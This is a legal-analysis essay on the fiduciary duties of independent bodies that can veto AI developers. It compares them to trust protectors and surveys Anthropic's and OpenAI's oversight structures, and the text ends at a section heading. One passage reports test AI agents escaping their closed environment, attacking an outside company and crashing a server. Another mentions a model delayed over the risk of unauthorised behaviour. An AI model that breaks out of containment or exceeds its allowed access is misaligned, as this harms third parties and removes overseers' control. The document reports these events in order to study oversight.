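# Fiduciary Duties of Independent Bodies That Can Veto AI Developers

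## What a trust protector is, and why the comparison fits AI safety bodies

A trust protector is someone other than the trustee who holds powers over a trust, most often the power to block the trustee's actions by withholding consent. Lawyers developed the role for trusts that hold family wealth. Some developers of advanced AI have since given a similar role to a group of outsiders, who can block a decision on safety grounds or choose the directors who can. Very little law deals directly with such groups. The nearest rules to borrow are probably those of trust law, which has dealt for some decades with arrangements in which one party decides and another holds a veto.

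### Trusts and the people in them

A trust begins when one person, the settlor, hands property to another, the trustee, to manage for the benefit of others, the beneficiaries. The trustee becomes the legal owner but may not treat the property as its own. The settlor writes the terms, usually in a deed, and afterwards has only the rights that the deed reserves.

Suppose Ruth owns £2 million of shares in a family bakery. She transfers them to a trust company in Bermuda to hold for her three grandchildren, and the deed lets the company pay out capital to any of them when it thinks fit. The company votes the shares and signs the cheques, but it cannot spend any of the trust's money on itself beyond its fee. Ruth worries that nobody at the company has ever met the grandchildren, so she adds a clause requiring the written consent of Samuel, her accountant for thirty years, before the company pays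 out any capital. Samuel is the protector. If the eldest grandchild asks for £200,000 to open a restaurant and the trust company agrees, Samuel can stop the payment, but he cannot order the company to make one.

Samuel has a consent power, or veto. A veto holder is anyone with such a power, whether in a family trust or over an AI developer.

The trust company is a fiduciary, which means the law requires it to use its power for someone else or for a stated purpose, not for its own advantage. The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025), on commissions that lenders paid to car dealers, treats "single-minded loyalty" as central to the idea and gives trustees and company directors as settled examples. Fiduciaries must not profit from their position or let their own interests conflict with it unless the person they serve gives informed consent.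 They may serve several people whose interests clash, as Ruth's trust company does, if they choose among them disinterestedly. Whether Samuel is also a fiduciary is less clear and depends on the deed and local law.

A purpose trust has no beneficiaries and instead serves a stated aim, such as holding a company's shares so that the company keeps to its mission. The law firm Appleby's *Purpose trusts* (2026) explains that common law courts were long reluctant to accept these trusts because no beneficiary could enforce them. Legislation removed this obstacle, in Bermuda from 1989. Under Delaware's provision, as published by Counsel Stack, such a trust is not invalid just because it has no beneficiary, and its terms can appoint someone to enforce it, known as the enforcer.

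### Where protectors came from and what they can do

Protectors became common in offshore trusts from the mid to late 1980s, according to *A and 6 others v C and 13 others* (Briggs and Richards, 2026), the Privy Council's March 2026 judgment on protectors' vetoes. The Privy Council is the London court that hears final appeals from Bermuda. The family in that case followed the usual pattern. Bermudian trust companies replaced many of its English trustees in 1989 and 1990, and the beneficiaries, who lived in England, hardly knew the new trustees. A few years later, a scheme called "Operation Protector" added standard protector clauses to nearly all of the family's trusts, which together held property worth billions of pounds. The protectors were two Jersey companies, which shows that a protector does not have to be an old friend or even an individual.

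According to Huber's *Trust Protectors* (2017), American settlors who moved assets abroad in the 1980s worried about handing control to a professional they did not know in an unfamiliar country, so they often named a family friend or a lawyer as protector. IFC Review's *Solving the Mystery of the Trust Protector* rejects this offshore origin as "unfounded" and traces the role to the "trust advisers" of American and British cases, some of them nearly a century old. The disagreement matters in practice because courts usually held the older advisers to a trustee's duties, while most offshore jurisdictions took the position that a protector was not a fiduciary.

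In the United States, the role grew into what lawyers call the directed trust. Morley and Sitkoff (2018) observe in *Making Directed Trusts Work* that for centuries trust law assumed the power to run a trust belonged to its trustee. In a directed trust, some of that power goes to a trust director, adviser or protector, who holds no title to the property. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the states, approved an act on directed trusts in 2017. Stetson University's *Trust Protectors* counts at least 38 states with statutes that use one of these terms.

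"Protector" is "not a term of art", as Briggs and Richards put it, and a protector's powers depend on the trust deed. Trustees often need the protector's consent for certain decisions. In the Bermuda case, they needed the protectors' "prior written consent" to pay out capital and to sell or vote the family's shares in a large company. Many protectors can also remove and replace the trustee. The Bermuda protectors could do so only in an emergency, but it was up to them to decide whether there was one. The widest powers are over the terms of the trust itself. They include adding or excluding beneficiaries, moving the trust to another country's law and, in some American trusts, amending the deed or ending the trust. Huber compares several of these to the powers of a court.

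Trust deeds also cover cases where protectors cannot exercise their veto. Under the Bermuda deed, if the protectors could not agree among themselves, the trustees could go ahead after consulting each of them. If no protector was in office, the trustees did not need consent until someone filled the vacancy. Letting trustees act by default may suit a family waiting for its money, but it is questionable for a dangerous product.

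### How the parts line up

The AI developers that have accepted such an outside veto are public benefit corporations (PBCs), not trusts. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter defines a PBC as a for-profit company with one or more stated public benefits. Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the benefit named in its certificate of incorporation, its founding document. Anthropic's stated benefit is to build and look after advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good. But benefit corporations lack strong mechanisms to keep the profit motive from taking priority over social goals, as an analysis in Lawfare points out. Founders try to fill this gap with a safety body, meaning an independent board, committee or group of trustees with power over the developer's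 decisions.

In this comparison, the founders correspond to the settlor. They write the terms early, before much money is at stake. The developer's board is the trustee, which manages daily operations and makes proposals. The safety body is the protector, which manages nothing and can only respond. The developer's stated mission corresponds to the trust's purpose, so a purpose trust is a closer match than Ruth's trust.

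Both of the main protector powers have counterparts in real companies. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent can block company actions "relating to safety and security". This is a consent power much like Samuel's. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has something closer to the power to replace trustees. It is a Delaware purpose trust with a special class of shares that lets its trustees elect a majority of the company's directors. Although the LTBT's members are trustees of their own trust, they have the same role towards the company that a protector has towards a trustee.

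John Morley, a Yale law professor, was the Reporter (in effect the lead drafter) for the uniform act on directed trusts. He then served as outside counsel in the design of Anthropic's trust, which he and his co-counsel describe in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023). His work on both suggests that the likeness between trust protectors and AI safety bodies is more than a coincidence, though it does not mean a court would treat a safety body as a protector.

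Company directors, auditors and regulators resemble a safety body less than a trust protector does. Directors make the decision themselves, and in an ordinary Delaware corporation they must seek to maximise its long-term value for stockholders (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). Auditors examine and report, and the outside evaluators who test AI systems are in a similar position because they "can look and warn, but not stop" (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026, *Who Can Say No?*). Regulators may be able to stop a product, but only within their own borders, and their authority comes from a statute rather than from the company's founders.

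The law on trust protectors is still developing, so AI safety bodies that borrowed from it would not get a settled set of rules. Briggs and Richards quote a Jersey judge with long experience of trusts who found "scant judicial authority" on what protectors owe when a deed requires their consent.

### Where the comparison strains

The biggest difference is in who gets hurt. The deed names Ruth's grandchildren, who can go to court if the trust company cheats them. The people whom a dangerous AI model might harm are strangers to the company that built it. Delaware's PBC statute requires directors to weigh these people's interests but provides that this requirement creates no duty to them. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, the Harvard paper behind the Forum's post, describe the mission guardians of AI companies as "agents without principals", answerable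 to nobody but themselves. Purpose trusts also lack beneficiaries who can sue, so the legislature provided for an enforcer. Trust law therefore has a partial answer, provided that the enforcer is someone suitable.

A bad decision may also be harder to undo in AI than in a trust. If a trustee pays the wrong person, a court can often make the trustee restore the money. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but once it has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, it cannot recall the copies. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over irreversible decisions is meaningful only if somebody can prevent them beforehand. This is a reason to have a veto, which works in advance, and to expect less from the remedies trust law usually falls back on, such as compensation.

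AI safety bodies also have less time than trust protectors. The Bermudian trustees began proposing a division of the family's property in 2017, and the protectors indicated that they would probably refuse. In January 2021 the trustees asked the court on what grounds the protectors could refuse, and they got the final answer in March 2026. A developer with a finished model and a competitor close behind makes decisions in days or weeks, so a safety body could not take such a question to court in the middle of a release. If its founders want the members to know what they may consider, they have to write it down beforehand.

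Settlors appoint protectors partly because a protector is likely to know the family better than a distant trust company does. A safety body, by contrast, generally knows less about the model than the people who made it, and depends on them for the facts. Morley and colleagues report that Anthropic's trustees have a broad right to request information under an agreement with the company, but that the company may withhold some of it, for instance to keep customers' information confidential.

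Finally, a company board differs from a trustee, who owns property and holds it for other people. Directors own none of the company's assets. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, they manage its business, except where the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. They also answer to stockholders who legitimately want a return. In the case that Greco and Guarnera discuss, a Delaware court held in July 2026 that PBC directors need not seek the highest price when control of the company changes hands, but the stockholders' money is still one of the three interests they must balance. In principle, Samuel checks a trustee whose loyalties match his own, whereas a safety body checks a board that has a lawful reason to favour release. Any rule that tells protectors to defer to trustees assumes that their loyalties match, so applying it to safety bodies requires a separate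 argument.

### An invented case

Tarnbrook is an invented AI developer, a Delaware PBC whose stated public benefit is to develop advanced AI safely for the good of humanity. Under an unusual clause its founders put in the certificate of incorporation, the board may not release any model above a set level on the company's risk scale without the safety body's prior written consent. The body has five members, none of them a Tarnbrook employee, and consent requires three votes.

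Tarnbrook's own tests have now placed a new model above the level. The directors have voted to release it anyway. They believe the release is lawful and the safeguards are good enough, and they expect a competitor to launch something similar within the month. They have sent the safety body the test results and asked for an answer within ten days. The one-sentence clause gives no grounds for refusing and mentions no duties, and nothing else in the certificate identifies anyone who could sue the five members.

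## What existing AI safety bodies can block

Tarnbrook's safety body can stop a model by withholding its consent. Founders of real AI companies have rarely written down such a power so explicitly. The bodies closest to Tarnbrook's are Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business. Each draws its powers from several legal documents. Some of these powers could stop a release at once, while others would take weeks to have any effect or would depend on other people's cooperation.

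### Four kinds of power

A direct veto applies to the release itself. At Tarnbrook it is a consent requirement, so a model cannot be released until three members vote yes. A company may instead give the body a right to halt, which lets the company release the model unless the members object in time. A body that is too busy to answer will therefore block every release under a consent requirement but none under a right to halt, though the two can look alike on paper.

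Some bodies choose the directors, who can then stop a release. This power is wider than a veto because directors can also replace the chief executive or order more testing. It is also less certain because directors make their own decisions.

A right to advance notice requires the company to tell the body before it acts. Notice alone doesn't stop the company, though a body that can also remove directors may be able to use that power in time. Powers to advise or audit are weaker still, since they leave the company free to go ahead.

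How hard it is to remove a power depends on the legal instrument that grants it. A company's charter (its certificate of incorporation) is usually the strongest private instrument, because changing it takes a formal vote. A charter can create a special class of shares whose only use is to elect directors. A trust deed (or trust agreement) governs the trustees who hold such shares but does not by itself give them power over the company. A contract lasts until the parties agree to change it, which offers little protection if the same people control both parties. A settlement with a regulator adds an outside party that can object to changes, and a statute applies without the company's consent. A company policy is the weakest of these instruments, since management or the board can usually rewrite it.

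### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The LTBT's power over the board rests on a single share of Class T stock. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus dated two days before the company's listing, the trust can generally remove its directors as well as elect them, but the stock carries no vote on general stockholder matters and no claim on the company's money. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, adds that the share has no expiry date. The trust fills four of the seven seats on the board, as Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, reports, and stockholders elect the other three in votes that the founders control through a special share of their own. Under Nasdaq's rules, the trust's power over the board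 makes Anthropic a "controlled company", according to a Reuters article, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

With four of the seven board seats, the trust would lose its majority if it lost one. Sharma (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that one of the four needs an additional approval under the proposed charter. Without that approval, or with one of its seats vacant, the trust would have only three directors on the board. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) counted three trust-elected directors in early October 2026 (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan) and one vacancy. The charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties. Amodei was one of the other three directors, so if those three had supported a release that the trust's three opposed, he could have decided the vote.

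If Tarnbrook's five members had this arrangement instead of their consent clause, they could ask the directors they elected to reconsider. If those directors refused, the members could remove them, find and elect replacements, and wait for the new board to meet and reverse the decision. The replacements might also refuse to reverse it, because they too would have to weigh the stockholders' financial interests. The members probably could not do all this within their ten days unless they already had candidates ready.

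The power to choose directors probably works better as a gradual influence than as a quick intervention. A director who knows the trust can remove her has a reason to take safety seriously all year, and trustees who choose well may never need to remove anyone. Anthropic seems to have intended something like this. When it announced the trust in 2023, it expected the board to make the important decisions and the trust to stay out of day-to-day ones. The trustees were to focus on longer-range matters, such as whether the company's leaders had good reason to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market.

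#### Who decides on a release

The prospectus leaves some doubt about who makes the final decision on a particular model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit mandate to defer to the board. According to Sharma's summary of the prospectus, before each release an internal team looks for capabilities that could help cyberattackers, and the company may then delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. The board's safety and risk committee helps with oversight. In October its members were Narasimhan and Liddell, both elected by the trust.

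Under a separate document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company prepares Risk Reports. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on the resulting plans. Ordinarily, neither the board nor the trust has to agree.

One exception gives the LTBT something close to a direct veto. Sharma explains that both the board and the LTBT must explicitly approve the Risk Report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little risk, given the risks that other AI systems pose anyway. The exception is well chosen, because a competitive market makes this argument tempting and every developer can use it at once. But it covers only one argument, and the people who write the report have some control over how heavily they rely on it. They could argue instead that the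 safeguards are strong, and perhaps never need the trust's approval. Sharma also asks who makes sure that the company obtains the necessary approvals before it proceeds, and how the trust, the board and management would resolve a disagreement.

The trustees' consent power comes from a company policy, whereas their power to elect directors comes from the charter. If Anthropic removed the approval requirement from its policy, the trustees' remedy would presumably be to complain to the directors they had elected.

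#### The "major decisions" the trust can block

Theo Francis of the Wall Street Journal reported in October 2026 that the trust could block important company decisions (published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, 2026). He also called the trust opaque because Anthropic had not disclosed its terms. Anthropic disclosed them four days later, when it made its registration statement public. As Sharma notes, the company filed the trust agreement and the proposed charter with that statement.

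Published accounts identify fewer decisions than "important decisions" might suggest. One is the approval of Risk Reports that rely on the comparison with other developers. Another is the conversion of Class T stock into ordinary shares, which required the trust's consent under the charter in force in early October, according to loops. Such a conversion would end the trust's power over the board, so this veto protects that power without adding to it. The trustees also have a say in most changes to the trust's terms, although large enough majorities of stockholders can override them.

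For other major business decisions, the trust's stated right is only to advance notice. Morley and colleagues write that the charter entitles it to notice of certain key board actions that may materially affect the company's business or organisation. Anthropic called these terms "protective provisions", a phrase start-up investors normally use for a list of things the company may not do without their consent. That may have led some readers to think the trust can block these decisions. Both descriptions date from 2023, and Anthropic has since amended its charter, so the trust may have gained consent rights that they do not mention.

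On this evidence, the trust's directors can block decisions by voting together, but the trustees cannot themselves refuse a merger, a large contract or an ordinary model release in the way that Samuel can refuse a payment.

#### Advice

Besides choosing directors, the trustees advise the board and leadership on AI's benefits and risks, as Anthropic said when it announced a new trustee. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that they advise the leadership on major decisions. One such decision was the limited rollout of the company's Mythos model, according to the Financial Times in *Anthropic's IPO set to test external trust with power over board*. The trustees also comment publicly, as they do at the end of the 2026 Public Benefit Report from Anthropic (2026).

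Advice from the LTBT carries more weight than advice from an ordinary consultant because the trustees can replace most of the board. Their practical influence may therefore be greater than their formal powers over a release. It is also much harder for outsiders to measure, because there is usually no public record when an adviser talks the company out of something.

### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

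OpenAI's arrangement came out of negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. In 2024 OpenAI, then a nonprofit with a business underneath it, proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of that business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorneys general pressed for a different plan. The business became a PBC under the nonprofit's control, and in October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object, in return for a list of commitments. The fullest public version of these commitments is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed. A California court can hear disputes about the memorandum, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent.

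The Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and can also remove them. It is a broader version of what the LTBT has, since it covers the whole board and not just a majority. The power comes from a special class of shares called Class N, and the Foundation keeps it for as long as it holds them. Only the Foundation's own board can decide to give them up. (Anthropic also has Class N stock, but there it has almost no votes.)

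The Foundation has a set of consent powers too. The PBC needs its prior written approval to do any of the following:

- amend the PBC's corporate governance guidelines;
- change the statement of its mission in the charter;
- sell the company or its material assets, or agree to do so;
- issue more Class N shares;
- create or issue other stock that can vote on directors, with an exception for certain Class B shares;
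- alter the charter or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N holder for harm.

These powers are much like the vetoes a careful settlor gives a protector over changes to the trust deed. They keep the Foundation in control of the company, but they do not let it block the release of a model, however dangerous. The Foundation relies on its Safety and Security Committee for that.

#### What the committee can stop

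The committee belongs to the Foundation, not the PBC. It can require "mitigation measures", up to and including halting the release of a model or AI system, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow release. OpenAI therefore cannot answer an objection from the committee just by showing that the model passed its tests. The California Attorney General and the Delaware Department of Justice both secured this commitment, in almost identical terms.

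The California agreement also provides for a contract between the Foundation and the PBC that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. This appears to be a consent power like the one at Tarnbrook, but the wording is imprecise. An approval right might require the company to bring every new model to the committee and wait for approval, or it might let the company proceed unless the committee intervenes. "Effective" could mean that the right works in practice, or that it falls slightly short of a formal right of approval.

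The contract would presumably settle the question, but OpenAI has not published it. OpenAI also has not explained which actions count as relating to safety and security, as Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by two advocacy groups, complains in its September review of OpenAI's compliance. The September 2024 resolution in which the nonprofit's board first gave the committee its authority is also unpublished. But OpenAI agreed to give California's attorney general the contract and any material amendments promptly. The Foundation must also notify him before it materially changes the committee's authority, which suggests that such changes are possible and that his protection lies partly in having time to object.

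OpenAI's published procedure suggests a right to halt. The company's Preparedness Framework is its policy for deciding whether a model is safe to release. Under it, an internal advisory group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Stokel-Walker reports that the decision then goes to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates. The version in force in September 2026 dated from April 2025, before the restructuring. Not For Private Gain notes that it did not mention the committee's power to stop deployment. An employee who followed the framework might therefore not learn that the committee had this power.

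#### How the committee has used its powers

Even so, the committee has used them. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript. Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay". Many other times, it had asked for more information before its final review, which delayed the model until it got an answer. He reported no pushback from the company.

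Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that a safety body can delay a leading developer, and it deserves some weight because he gave it in court. The reference to a final review suggests that models routinely reach the committee before release, even if the framework omits this step. But the testimony says only that the committee "requested" delays, although it can order a halt. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Agreeing to a short delay also doesn't show how a company would respond if the committee refused to approve a release.

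Other delays at OpenAI are not necessarily uses of the veto. In late September 2026 the company held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. This looks like an ordinary management decision. The committee may have played a part, but the announcement is not evidence that it did.

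An incident two months earlier exposed a different limit. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. According to Not For Private Gain, around 700 AI agents took part. On 27 June OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests did not need to stop. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed its cyber tests three days later.

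No release took place, so a power to halt releases would not have helped. The decision to resume testing was the one that needed a veto. On paper, the committee's remit is broad enough to include that decision, since the committee oversees safety practices in both the development and deployment of models, and restarting a risky test seems to be an action relating to safety and security. Whether its approval right extends that far depends on the unpublished contract. A veto would also have required someone to tell the committee about the decision, and it is not publicly known whether anyone did. OpenAI has since assigned the committee to oversee the investigation.

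Tarnbrook's clause has the same gap, because the board can train a model, test it and let employees use it without consent. Founders who worry about what a model might do inside the company would need the veto to apply earlier, such as at the start of a large training run or before the first test with internet access.

#### Changes in 2026

The committee's formal powers do not appear to have changed in 2026, but its membership has. In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the LTBT's five original trustees, to its board and to the committee. He attends the PBC's board as a non-voting observer. His appointment met a condition in the California agreement that at least one Foundation director besides Kolter stay off the PBC's board. The other nine of the Foundation's 11 directors sit on both boards, according to the campaign page *OpenAI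 Report Card*.

OpenAI is reportedly planning to list on the stock market in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain wants the company to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the committee's contractual rights would survive the listing. The Foundation could protect its position by refusing to approve new stock that votes on directors. The committee's approval right is less secure because it comes from a contract between two boards with nearly the same members.

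### Auditors and standards bodies

In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot that brings outside evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that will independently evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and how closely its models behave as the company intends. The protocols provide for a secure on-site environment and discussions with employees, and cover conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors get closer access than a trust protector normally has to a trustee's files, but they cannot stop a release.

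Auditors whose role has firmer backing also lack a veto. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for outside auditors through voluntary commitments by the companies, while Illinois's SB 315 does so by statute, which makes an audit harder to avoid. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also reportedly discussed an industry standards body. Such a body could write rules for releases, but it could only advise unless the companies gave it the power to enforce them, by contract or in their charters.

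Auditors may be most useful to a body that has a veto. OpenAI's committee consists of part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff. On-site auditors could give the committee facts that do not come from the management it is supposed to check. The same help would benefit Tarnbrook's members, who have ten days and a file of the company's own test results.

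### Powers, instruments and known uses

| Body | Power | Legal instrument | Known uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's LTBT | Elects and removes four of seven directors, with an extra approval for one seat | Charter, through the single Class T share | Three of its directors were in office in early October 2026 |
| Anthropic's LTBT | Must approve Risk Reports that rely heavily on the risks other AI systems already pose | Company policy | None known |
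| Anthropic's LTBT | Must consent before its special stock becomes ordinary stock | Charter, as it stood before the listing | None known |
| Anthropic's LTBT | Receives advance notice of certain major board actions | Charter | Not public |
| Anthropic's LTBT | Advises the board and leadership | The company's description of the trust's role | Advice on the limited rollout of Mythos |
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints and removes all PBC directors | Class N shares; agreements with two attorneys general | Two directors joined both boards in July 2026 |
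| OpenAI Foundation | Must approve six kinds of structural change | Class N shares; agreements with two attorneys general | None known |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can halt a release; has an "effective approval right" over safety and security actions | Board resolution of 2024; agreements with two attorneys general; unpublished contract | Two formal requests for delay, and other delays while it waited for information |
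| Outside assessors at OpenAI | Examine and report | Protocols for the company's pilot | First phase announced in November 2026 |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Examine and report | Voluntary commitments | None known |
| Auditors under Illinois SB 315 | Examine and report | Statute | None known |

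## When a veto holder is a fiduciary

Tarnbrook's five members have ten days to answer the board, and the clause that gives them their veto mentions no duties. If they are fiduciaries despite that omission, they must use the veto for the company's stated purpose and may have to justify their decision to a judge. Otherwise, they are free to refuse because they dislike the chief executive, or consent because one of them hopes for a job.

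### Personal and fiduciary powers

The holder of a personal power may use it however they like within its terms. Such powers are common in family trusts. Morley and Sitkoff give the example of a husband who leaves property in trust for his wife's lifetime and lets her decide, in her will, which of his descendants receive it afterwards. She can favour one grandchild without giving a reason. A trustee choosing among the same descendants would have to be loyal, prudent and impartial.

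Courts first look at the governing document. If it says that the holder acts in a non-fiduciary capacity, and local law allows such a term, courts usually find that the holder is not a fiduciary. In 2017, Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed a complaint against a protector-like "trust director" of the Mount family's trust for this reason.

If the document doesn't say whether a power is fiduciary, it matters whom the power is meant to benefit and whether it belongs to a person or an office. Under the Restatement, an influential summary of American trust law, a power solely for its holder's benefit is not fiduciary. A personal power to choose who gets trust property normally ends when its holder dies, while a fiduciary's power over distributions passes to the next person in the office.

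These signs can conflict. Ruth named Samuel himself and provided for no successor, which makes his veto look personal. But he gains nothing from it, and she gave it to him to protect her grandchildren. A court would probably give more weight to those last two facts and treat him as a fiduciary.

The Privy Council's Bermuda ruling supports that guess. The deeds defined the protectors' powers precisely but gave no guidance on how to use them. According to Conventus Law's *Protectors in the Cayman Islands*, the judges treated the powers as fiduciary, with all the usual constraints, and the dispute was about how far those constraints went. The protectors in this case were paid professionals, though family friends sometimes fill the role. Conventus Law expects the Cayman courts to follow the ruling and says protectors' powers there are already typically fiduciary. In the 1990s, a judge in the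 Isle of Man appeal *Rawcliffe v Steele* had already written that a protector should give "proper consideration" to the trustees' proposals.

### What the American statutes presume

American states have mostly dealt with the question by statute, and their answers differ. Section 808 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law from 2000, presumed that anyone with a "power to direct" a trustee was a fiduciary, unless that person was a beneficiary. This wording fits a veto badly because Samuel can stop the trust company but cannot direct it to do anything. Morley and Sitkoff call the section's rule on when trustees must obey directions a failure because no state that legislated specifically on directed trusts had adopted it. In 2018 the Uniform Law Commission deleted that rule and referred states to its new act, but many states that had enacted the whole code still have the old text.

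The Uniform Directed Trust Act of 2017 applies to almost any power over a trust held by someone who is not serving as trustee, whatever title the deed gives that person. This includes vetoes, because the official comments list the power to grant permission before a trustee acts. The holder, called a trust director, has the same duty and liability as a trustee "in a like position and under similar circumstances", and one who shares the power with others has the duties of a co-trustee. Vermont has enacted this rule, and the Vermont Statutes' *Duty and liability of trust director* extends it to the "exercise or nonexercise" of a power. A director who never answers a trustee's request for permission can therefore be liable, just like one who refuses it. The settlor can reduce these duties only as far as local law lets her reduce a trustee's.

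The act has exceptions. It does not apply to:

- personal powers to choose who receives trust property;
- powers to appoint or remove a trustee or trust director;
- a settlor's power over a trust that she can revoke;
- a beneficiary's power that affects only his or her own interest;
- powers that must be non-fiduciary for the settlor's federal tax plan to work.

Doctors acting in their professional capacity, for example when deciding whether a settlor is still competent, also owe no duty under the act unless the deed imposes one.

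The exception for appointing and removing trustees fits poorly with the act's other rules. A protector who can veto a payment owes a trustee's duties, but one who can dismiss the trustee for proposing it owes none under the act, even though dismissal may be the greater power. Morley and Sitkoff defend the exception on practical grounds. Lawyers were already writing such powers into ordinary trusts long before directed trusts became common, and the holder did not have to show cause. That adequately explains the exception for families, but it is a poor model for AI developers, because a rule with the same exception would impose duties on a committee that can halt one release but not on an outside group that can replace the whole board.

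Delaware law matters most here because the leading developers with safety bodies are incorporated there. Section 3313, in the Delaware Code's *Administrative Provisions* chapter on trusts, covers anyone with authority to "direct, consent to or disapprove" a fiduciary's decisions. Such people are fiduciaries when they use that authority, unless the governing instrument provides otherwise. The uniform act has the same default, but Delaware lets the settlor remove it completely. Unlike Vermont's statute, section 3313 does not expressly cover a failure to act, so a protector who ignored a request might be able to argue that they were not acting as a fiduciary.

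A minority of states instead presume that a trust protector is not a fiduciary. Alaska's statute frees a trust protector from fiduciary liability unless the deed imposes it, and Arizona's has a similar default. In South Dakota, a "trust protector" is not a fiduciary by default, but an "investment trust advisor" or "distribution trust advisor" must be one, regardless of the deed's terms.

| Law | Is a veto holder a fiduciary if the deed does not address the point? | Can the deed change that? |
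|---|---|---|
| Uniform Trust Code, section 808 (original text) | Presumably, if a veto counts as a power to direct | Yes, since the rule is only a presumption |
| Uniform Directed Trust Act | Yes, with a trustee's duties | Only as far as it could for a trustee |
| Delaware, section 3313 | Yes | Yes, completely |
| Alaska and Arizona | No, if the holder is a protector | Yes, by imposing duties |
| South Dakota | No for a protector, yes for an investment or distribution adviser | Yes for a protector, no for the advisers |

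Samuel would have a trustee's duties if Ruth's trust moved from Bermuda to Vermont, but he might have none if it moved to South Dakota, even though the deed and his veto would be the same.

### Four legal forms for a safety body

A safety body's members can be trustees, directors, parties to a contract or public officials. A court would start from that legal role when deciding what duties they owe, so a founder who chooses the role for tax or publicity reasons may determine those duties without realizing it.

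Trustees who vote shares, as the LTBT's do, are the easiest case because being trustees makes them fiduciaries, so no court needs to compare them with protectors. As Morley and colleagues explain, they must use their powers so that the company combines profit with its mission and with a commitment to the people it affects. Delaware would let the trust agreement greatly reduce the trustees' duties, but the Delaware Code does not allow a trust to excuse a fiduciary's own "wilful misconduct", which it defines as intentional wrongdoing. These are duties under the trust, and corporate law separately determines what the trustees owe the company and its other stockholders.

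Directors who sit on a committee are also fiduciaries, because they are directors. The members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee sit on the Foundation's board, so they still owe the Foundation their duties as directors when they consider a release. A resolution setting up the committee could define its task, but it could not free a director to vote as she pleases. However, the committee belongs to one corporation and its veto applies to another, so its members' duties to the Foundation don't automatically extend to the company whose model they hold back.

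Outsiders on a panel are much harder to classify. Suppose first that the panel exists only under a contract, in which Tarnbrook promises five experts not to release a model without their approval. People may generally use their contractual rights in their own interest, subject to the terms and to a modest duty of good faith. The experts would be fiduciaries only if they had undertaken to act for someone else, and being described as "independent" in the contract is not quite such an undertaking.

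The location of Tarnbrook's clause in its certificate of incorporation strengthens the argument for duties. Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law lets a certificate give some of the board's powers to other people, who then take on the board's "powers and duties" to that extent. Tarnbrook's five members hold part of a decision that would otherwise belong to the directors alone. They could reply that they manage nothing and that the board still decides what to propose. Section 3313 provides a second argument. Its chapter defines a governing instrument broadly enough to include any document that creates or defines a fiduciary's powers. Read literally, that includes a company's certificate. But the chapter belongs to Delaware's law of estates and trusts, and a court might well refuse to stretch it so far. The five members can't safely assume either that they have duties or that they have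 none.

A legislature could also create a safety body with a veto. Its members would be public officials or close to being so, and a court would normally ask whether they had stayed within the statute, followed the required procedure and reached a rational decision. Fiduciary law would have little role unless the statute applied it. The legislature would have to write its own rules on conflicts of interest and personal liability.

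### Is a trust that elects most directors a controlling stockholder?

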